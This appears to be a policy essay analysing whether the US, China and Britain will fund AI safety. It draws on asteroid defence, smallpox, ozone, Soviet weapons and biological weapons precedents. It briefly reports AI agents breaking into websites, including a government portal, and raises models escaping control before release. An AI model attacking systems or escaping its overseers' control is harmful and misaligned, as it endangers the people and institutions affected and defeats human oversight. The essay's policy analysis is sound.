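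The benefit must also outweigh the danger from the careful firm's own models and from the extra competition. Suppose a fourth, more careful firm joins the three developers in the earlier example, whose total risk was 27.1 per cent. The new firm has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself, and its example cuts each rival's chance from 10 to 8 per cent. The total falls to 25.2 per cent, so the world is safer with the careful firm. If the extra competition also makes the rivals hurry, so that their chances fall only to 9 per cent, the total is 27.7 per cent and the world would be safer without it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

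Amodei acknowledges that a leading firm has more influence but also speeds up the field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that its safety standard is still far too low. If he is right, other firms could copy everything Anthropic does and still be dangerous.

Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That gives anyone who believes their own side is safer a reason to race. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this.

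Even if Anthropic makes the industry safer by taking part, that does not justify its present speed. Amodei writes in a footnote that a firm behind the leader can still push others to improve, though less strongly. A careful firm could then give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence, but it might lose its business. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, the process that Amodei wants the law to slow down.

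## Past cases of one great power paying for global protection

Great powers have faced decisions about whether to pay for global protection for more than half a century, while frontier AI firms have faced such choices for only a few years. Five cases show how the powers decided: the search for dangerous asteroids, the eradication of smallpox, the protection of the ozone layer, the securing of Soviet weapons and the American renunciation of biological weapons. The useful questions about each case are how much one power paid, whether its own benefit exceeded the whole cost, whether paying gave a rival an advantage, and whether the effort could succeed without others. Historians write more about protection that somebody supplied than about protection that nobody did, so the five cases are not a random sample.

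### The search for asteroids

Asteroid defence is the usual example of what Barrett called a single best effort, and here the United States has come closest to paying alone. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across, any of which could cause a global catastrophe if it hit Earth. Landis, Johnson and Fast report in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, and that NASA-funded projects had found more than 98 per cent of the roughly 30,000 near-Earth objects known when they wrote.

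NASA's original plan, from the early 1990s, was an international asteroid survey using six new telescopes. The equipment would cost about $50 million, and running it would cost $10 million to $15 million a year. Nobody built the network, so NASA began by refitting older, little-used telescopes. A 2009 National Academies report, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good*, found no other country with an active, government-sponsored search.

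American self-interest was enough to justify this first asteroid search. The search cost about $600 million, according to Newberry (2021) in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* Before the search, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across would hit the Earth in the next century was about 1 in 5,000, and NASA thought such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity. Newberry assumes that early detection gives a 5 per cent chance of averting those deaths.

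A quarter of the American population is about 82.5 million people. Multiplying by 1 in 5,000, and then by a 5 per cent chance that early detection averts the deaths, gives 825 American lives saved in expectation, worth $5.8 billion at $7 million each. If the danger is spread evenly over the century and the benefit is discounted at 7 per cent, that falls to about $820 million, which is still more than the search cost. But the 5 per cent is a placeholder, and if the true chance were below about 3.6 per cent, the United States would have lost by paying for the search on its own.

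In 2005 Congress set a harder goal, to find 90 per cent of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. For years neither the administration nor Congress provided new money for it. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), NASA had found only about 45 per cent by April 2025. The programme that pays for the search had a budget of $41 million that year, and one full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office.

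The case for the United States to find these smaller asteroids for its own benefit is weaker. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) estimates that an asteroid large enough to devastate a region strikes about once every 30,000 years. The United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so the chance of such a strike on American territory is about 1 in 15,000 a century. NASA's next survey telescope, NEO Surveyor, will cost about $1.6 billion. To justify that by American lives alone, even without discounting, the average strike would have to kill about 3.4 million Americans, and the telescope would have to lead to all of those deaths being prevented. This calculation leaves out property damage, tsunamis and the few larger asteroids still to be found. Even so, most of the benefit goes to other countries, which may help explain why Congress set the goal long before anyone paid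 for it.

Congress is now paying for the NEO Surveyor telescope. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows that the White House requested $266.3 million for it in the 2026 budget, and The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress provided $300 million. For 2027, a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In July 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found the project still within budget and on schedule for its June 2028 launch date, but with thin reserves and problems with its detectors and test chamber. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that layoffs affected both the project's managers and the people building its hardware. In October NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready.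 The survey should take 10 to 12 years after launch, so NASA may reach the 2020 goal around 2040.

The United States has help in protecting the world from asteroids. NEO Surveyor has no international partners, but astronomers in other countries, many of them amateurs, do much of the follow-up work needed to determine an asteroid's orbit after it is sighted. Byers and Boley mention telescopes in Spain's Canary Islands that contribute to an international warning network. EarthSky (2025) reports that the European Space Agency is adding wide-angle telescopes called Flyeye.

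Other countries have also joined the work on deflecting asteroids. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by about half an hour. The mission cost a little over $300 million. An Italian satellite travelled with DART and photographed the impact, and in 2024 Europe launched a probe, Hera, to inspect the result. China has announced its own deflection test. The United States has become a less reliable supplier of some missions. *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead*, a 2026 news report from Arizona, describes the administration's second attempt to stop funding a probe already on its way to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass close to the Earth in 2029.

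Finding asteroids gives a rival no advantage, because NASA publishes their orbits and nobody can use a list of orbits as a weapon. But Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Melamed, in *Planetary Defense*, thinks the United States could launch a deflection mission alone but would face doubts about legality and liability, while a joint mission might mean sharing technology with potential adversaries. A failed deflection could also move the point of impact from one country to another. Byers and Boley find no agreement on who would decide or what would happen if a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoed a mission.

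### Smallpox

The United States had even more reason to pay for the eradication of smallpox, but it paid only a small part of the cost. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, and the WHO stepped up its efforts in 1967 under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), the official history by Frank Fenner and colleagues, puts the cost of the campaign from 1967 at about $300 million. Countries where smallpox was still common paid about $200 million of that, and foreign donors paid $98 million.

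Neither superpower eradicated smallpox alone, and the poorest participants paid most of the cost. The United States contributed about $30 million, roughly a tenth of the total, and American experts ran a large vaccination programme in West and Central Africa. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over two decades. India, which had the most cases in the final years, had to find and isolate them village by village with its own health workers.

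The United States had not had a case of smallpox since 1949, but it still vaccinated its children and checked travellers, at a cost of about $150 million in 1968. It could stop once the risk of importing the disease had fallen. Two years of savings would have covered the world's spending on the eradication campaign. Permanent savings would be worth about $2.1 billion at a 7 per cent discount rate, seven times the campaign's cost.

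The United States was therefore a privileged member by a wide margin, and so were some of the other rich countries together. Yet the campaign was always short of money. In 1966 the WHO's member states approved the campaign's budget of about $2.4 million a year by only two votes. The United States stood to save $150 million a year but did not fill the gap. Many officials doubted that eradication was possible because the WHO's campaign against malaria was failing, so they put Δp close to zero.

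American money alone could not have eradicated smallpox without other countries' cooperation. Eradication is a weakest-link good, because a single country with the disease could spread it to all the rest. But donors could help the countries that were furthest behind by paying for vaccine, vehicles and staff, and those countries had their own reasons to accept. The method was also easy to adopt. Freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent in the heat, and health workers could learn to use a new forked needle in minutes. The American company that owned the needle's patent waived its royalties.

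Cooperating to eradicate smallpox did not at first put either superpower at a disadvantage in the Cold War, but eradication later made the virus a more dangerous weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the secret Soviet biological weapons organisation, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Moscow responded by producing smallpox by the tonne. Western governments did not know this when they ended vaccination. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States bought enough vaccine for its whole population, which used up a few years of its savings from eradication.

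### The ozone layer

In the 1980s the American government came unusually close to calculating whether the privileged-group condition held. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what controls would be worth to the United States if every country adopted them and if only the United States did. Barrett and Sunstein have both drawn attention to the figures, which are in billions of 1985 dollars.

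| | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 1,352 | 3,554 |

If the United States had acted alone to cut CFCs, its benefit would have been 65 times the cost. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born, so it depended heavily on how the EPA valued lives in the distant future. But the government could have dismissed 98 per cent of the benefit and still gained by acting. The cost was low because substitutes for CFCs would soon be available.

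The United States had already tried acting with only a few other countries when it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway did the same around that time. World output of CFCs fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew and most European countries kept making CFC spray cans. The ban reduced the danger but did not remove it, and American manufacturers complained that they had borne the cost while European competitors kept their customers.

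The table shows why Washington wanted a treaty even though it would have gained by acting alone. If other countries joined, the American benefit would rise by $2.2 trillion at no further cost to the United States. Acting alone would bring only two fifths of the possible benefit, and Washington had no reason to settle for that if it could expect others to contribute. The danger was that other countries would expect the United States to act anyway and leave the work to it, as in Diekmann's game.

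Two things prevented that. An environmental group had sued the EPA to force it to regulate CFCs, so American companies expected strict rules at home whatever other governments did. They preferred rules that also bound their competitors, and in 1986 DuPont, the leading American producer, endorsed international limits. Members of Congress also proposed restricting imports from countries without similar controls, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 included the trade sanctions described earlier. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and China and India then joined.

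The American threat to act alone therefore helped to produce an agreement, but the trade rules and payments sustained it. Scientists can check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air, so the treaty did not depend on trust. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. Atmospheric measurements could not show whether a state had broken an agreement to slow AI development.

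### Securing Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left some 30,000 nuclear warheads in the hands of governments that could barely pay their soldiers. American officials feared that thieves or unpaid scientists would sell weapons, nuclear material or knowledge. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy the weapons. The department then spent roughly that much every year, or about $8 billion over two decades. Related programmes at the Energy and State Departments brought the total to well over $10 billion.

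American money helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996. By the early 2010s the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and about 30 missile submarines. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for dozens of bombs, out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan. The United States also paid to dismantle a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have produced anthrax for weapons.

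Some of this would have happened anyway, since an arms control treaty already required Moscow to eliminate many of the missiles. The better test is whether the spending made theft or an accident less likely. At $7 million for each life, $10 billion is worth spending if it saves about 1,430 Americans. The programme would meet that threshold if it cut the chance of a terrorist bomb killing 100,000 people in an American city by 1.4 percentage points. A reduction of that size seems plausible, but nobody can measure it. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not. No attack came, which could mean that the programme worked or that he had greatly overestimated the danger.

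The United States was the main payer but not the only one. In 2002 the Group of Eight agreed that the United States would raise up to $10 billion over the next decade and the other members up to $10 billion more. Norway and Britain helped dismantle submarines, Germany helped build plants for destroying chemical weapons, and Russia paid for much of the work on its own territory.

Paying could also have helped a rival. American critics objected that paying to scrap old Russian missiles freed Russian money for new ones, and Congress made the aid conditional on Russia limiting its military modernisation. Russia did build new missiles, but in the 1990s it was too poor to be much of a competitor, and the aid came mostly as equipment and contractors' work, which officials could not easily divert. Ukraine took a greater risk than the United States by giving up about 1,900 strategic warheads, which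 it did not fully control. In return it received fuel, aid and promises to respect its borders, but Russia broke its promise in 2014.

American money was useless unless inspectors and contractors could enter some of the most secret sites in the former Soviet Union. They got permission while Moscow needed help, but once Russia had recovered, it wanted the arrangement to end. It let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and stopped most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security at the end of 2014, although the danger of nuclear theft still concerned both countries.

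### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Britain had quietly ended its offensive programme in the 1950s, but the United States had a much larger arsenal to give up.

Nixon gave up little that he wanted when he renounced biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes a review in which officials doubted that the weapons were of much military use. Germs act slowly, the wind can blow them back on the side that releases them, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that continued American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. R was therefore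 small, which in the models of one-sided restraint corresponds to a winner's advantage close to zero.

The gesture seemed to succeed at first. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons, and more than 180 states have since joined. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary states, violated it from the start. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to apply new genetic methods to weapons. The Soviet programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many times as many as the American programme that Nixon had closed.

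The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only when a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An earlier sign came in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists believed them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

American restraint does not seem to have caused the Soviet expansion. Moscow had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s Soviet scientists were urging their leaders to catch up in genetics. Some Soviet officials also thought the United States was lying. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to suggest to Moscow that the United States had a secret programme. If so, American intelligence undermined the government's effort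 to make its restraint credible.

The Soviet Union spent money on a weapon it never used, and its programme caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk and risked a much worse leak. The United States saved money and removed the danger of a leak from its own laboratories, but for nearly two decades, without its knowledge, a hostile power was preparing plague, anthrax and smallpox for use against it. Continuing the American programme would not have protected Americans from these weapons. Better vaccines and intelligence might have, and the United States could still pursue both after renouncing biological weapons.

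### What the cases suggest for AI

The table answers the four questions for each case.

| Case | What one power paid | Did its own benefit exceed the whole cost? | Did a rival gain an advantage? | Could it succeed without others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search | United States: most of the cost and over 98% of discoveries | Probably for the largest asteroids, doubtful for smaller ones | No | Largely |
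| Smallpox | United States: about a tenth | Yes, about seven times over | Not at first, but the virus became a better weapon | No |
| Ozone layer | Each country paid for its own controls, and rich ones helped poor ones | Yes, for American controls alone | Some sales, until the treaty | Only in part |
| Soviet weapons | United States: most of the foreign aid | Plausibly, but nobody can measure it | A little, perhaps | No, it needed access |
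| Biological weapons | United States: its whole arsenal | Yes, because it gave up little | Yes, in secret | Only for its own share of the danger |

Funding AI safety research most resembles the asteroid search. One country can pay for the work and publish the results, and a rival that reads them gains safety without gaining much power. The asteroid record also suggests that a privileged member may deliver late. The United States met its first goal two years late and is likely to miss its second by about 20 years. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, safety research delayed that long would arrive too late to help.

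The analogy is weaker where others must use the research. If NASA deflected an asteroid, other countries would benefit without doing anything, but an American safety method makes a Chinese developer's AI safer only if the developer applies it. In this respect AI safety is closer to smallpox eradication, where the method spread because it was cheap, worked everywhere and gave each government something it already wanted.

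Nunn-Lugar is the closest precedent for helping a rival secure its own dangerous technology, as the United States might do by helping China protect its AI model weights. Russia accepted that kind of help only while it was weak. The United States could offer to pay, but China has plenty of money and would have to let foreigners near some of its most valuable secrets.

Slowing AI development resembles the ozone and biological weapons cases, in which states provided protection by refraining from an activity. Both cases show that a state can have good reason to restrain itself first, but not that its rivals will follow without some penalty for refusing, or that it will notice if they cheat. CFC manufacturers could also sell a substitute that did nearly the same job, an advantage that a slowdown in AI would lack.

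Most importantly, the sacrifice was small in both cases. CFCs did not decide which country was the strongest, and Nixon could still rely on nuclear weapons. If an American president believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, giving it up would be much more like giving up the nuclear arsenal itself. No great power in these cases gave up a weapon of that importance while a rival was still trying to build one.

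## What Washington and Beijing have supplied so far

The two governments' current AI policies are more direct evidence than any historical case. So far each has paid for or required some testing, and both have agreed to talk, but neither has accepted slower development. The American record is easier to follow because Congress publishes its budgets, while most of the evidence about China comes from its regulations and its leaders' statements.

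### The American testing centre

The main American agency for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

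For 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and said that up to $10 million should go to expanding this work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. In its 2027 request, NIST puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million and asks for $16 million more, mostly for rapid testing of American and foreign models. NIST's whole AI programme has 93 posts, and the request would add 34, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

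The administration asked for this increase while proposing to cut the rest of NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the agency's total budget would fall by 28 per cent, excluding projects that members of Congress added. But the administration justifies the extra money for CAISI mainly as a way to speed up innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance". Congress was still working on the budget when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

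Besides its money problems, the centre has had unstable leadership. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress awkward findings. An unpublished test may still help the American government, but developers and governments elsewhere can't learn from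 it.

### Britain and the 1 per cent benchmark

AP reports that CAISI has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. The table compares these sums with 1 per cent of each country's GDP, using GDP figures of $28 trillion for the United States and about $4 trillion for Britain. It also includes the $10 billion, ten-year set of AI measures from Shulman and Thornley's programme.

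| Spending | Amount a year | 1% of the country's GDP is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | 25,000 |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $27 million | 10,000 |
| All of NIST's AI work, 2026 | $56 million | 5,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 500 |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI measures | $1 billion | 280 |

Olson would have expected the United States to pay more than Britain because, on the earlier figures, the same reduction in risk is worth about 13 times as much to the United States. Yet Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so the United States seems to be free-riding on Britain.

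Britain may still be acting in its own interest. Spending $80 million a year for a decade would be worthwhile for Britain alone if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 60,000. Britain is also less likely to win the race, so it gives up little by examining other countries' models closely, and a respected institute gives it some influence over a technology it mostly doesn't control. The comparison covers only one agency in each country, however, and other parts of the American government also fund AI safety research.

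Jones's model justified spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or $280 billion a year for the United States, in about two thirds of its runs. Federal spending on AI safety is far lower. Even if it totalled 100 times CAISI's budget, it would be less than a two-hundredth of that sum. But Jones's figure covers a whole society's spending, including what firms pay for their own safety research, and assumes that nobody has rivals. The comparison can't show how much more the government should spend, or whether it could find enough good researchers to spend $280 billion well.

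Shulman and Thornley's measures are a fairer test, because they fit within an ordinary government budget and the case for them needs much weaker assumptions. CAISI's budget is about 1 per cent of the measures' yearly cost.

The administration is willing to spend far more on using AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration's 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 1,700 times what it wants for CAISI. Kovac's (2026) *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that the administration also pledged $5 billion in July for AI in government-backed science, although total federal research funding is set to fall.

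### What developers must do

No general federal law requires American developers to show that a frontier model is safe before they release it. Some states have gone further. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but they don't need permission under it to build or sell a model.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November, AP found, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.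 The accord requires little beyond what the leading firms were willing to do anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

China places more binding duties on its developers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government can therefore keep a product off the market, a power that Washington has not given CAISI. But these assessments focus on forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that escaped control before release.

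China's counterpart to CAISI and the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and research bodies, and it doesn't appear to publish a budget. Chinese state laboratories and universities study AI safety, but outsiders can't easily separate that work from the rest of their research, so it is unclear whether Beijing spends more than Washington or much less.

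### From "brakes" to "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September, after preparatory talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was due to meet next by November. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

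A channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. OpenAI's agents have broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

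The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told other leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

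Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", explaining that super intelligence "may be too super". This was a change of position, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

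The most specific result was on weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had said, more narrowly, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding. The understanding also does not require either side to give up an AI system. In September the United States had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of military AI and drones.

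Washington kept restricting China throughout these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent describes Washington's approach in much the same way.

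### Four explanations for low supply

Four explanations, each with different predictions, could account for a state supplying little safety. The state may not meet the privileged-group condition, it may meet the condition but misjudge the risk, it may be waiting for the other state to supply safety, or it may see racing as the safer course.

| Explanation | What should happen to spending on tests and research | What the state should do if its rival slows down first |
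|---|---|---|
| It does not meet the condition | Stay low even if officials accept a high estimate of the risk | Carry on as before |
| It misjudges the risk | Rise after convincing new evidence | Carry on until its own estimate changes |
| It is waiting for the other | Fall when another country pays more | Leave the work to its rival |
| It sees racing as safer | Be generous, especially for its own models | Use the longer lead to make its systems safer |

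The American government almost certainly meets the condition for more testing. Ten years of funding at the level CAISI has requested would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 1 in 2.4 million. Officials could reject that spending on cost-benefit grounds only if they thought the danger was close to zero or testing was nearly useless.

The case for a slowdown is different. Trump told Fox News in November that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). By the earlier break-even figures, a president would be right to reject rules that cost the United States $2 trillion if he put the whole risk at 0.1 per cent, but might be wrong to reject them if he put it at 10 per cent.

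There are signs that the administration underestimated the risk and is now raising its estimate. Between September and November, Trump went from refusing to slow AI development to promising guardrails, after AI agents had attacked real targets and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in alarm. The cost of safety did not change much over that period. But Trump may have been responding to voters instead of to a new estimate of the risk. His party had suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, where voters showed their dislike of data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director.

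Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers, and it may soon provide a better test. If they find the danger serious and CAISI's budget still doesn't grow, misjudgement will no longer be a good explanation. The centre's silence is also hard to reconcile with an honest wish to learn more, unless it is still testing models and reporting to officials in private.

There is little evidence that Washington is waiting for Beijing to pay for safety research. If both governments accepted the earlier estimates for the $10 billion of AI measures, the chance that both would hold back was less than 1 per cent. American officials also describe Chinese AI as a source of danger, and a government hoping to free-ride on Chinese safety work would presumably take some interest in its quality. Washington could more plausibly be relying on Britain, which tests many of the same companies'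 models. A cut in Britain's budget for this work would help test that possibility, since a free rider should respond by spending more.

Trump's insistence on joint guardrails makes restraint look more like a stag hunt than a volunteer's dilemma. In a volunteer's dilemma, the United States would relax its own limits once China had accepted one, rather than match China's limit as it would in a stag hunt.

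Officials' statements most clearly support the explanation that they believe racing is safer. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This belief would explain the chip controls, the $46 billion for infrastructure and the refusal to slow down, but not the small testing budget. A government that raced to be safe would want to know whether its own companies' systems were under control, and testing them would barely delay the companies.

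Officials' confidence in the American lead also weakens their argument for speed. Trump says the United States leads in AI "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a comfortable lead has the strongest reason to pause alone. A government that believes it has such a lead and still refuses to use any of it for a pause must think that a catastrophe is unlikely, that it would not be much worse than losing, or that a pause would not make AI safer. It may also want the economic and military rewards of winning for their own sake. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" fits that motive at least as well as it fits a concern for safety.

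For China, there is too little evidence to choose among the four. Xi's call for human control doesn't commit him to any expense, and a leader could make it for any of these reasons. Chinese companies have ordered few of the American H200 chips they can buy under licence, and Bessent thinks they want to build up their own chip industry. That could mean Beijing is racing, or only that it no longer trusts a supplier that keeps changing the rules. A published budget for China's safety association would be much better evidence, as would a rule that made developers test for loss of control before they used a new model internally.
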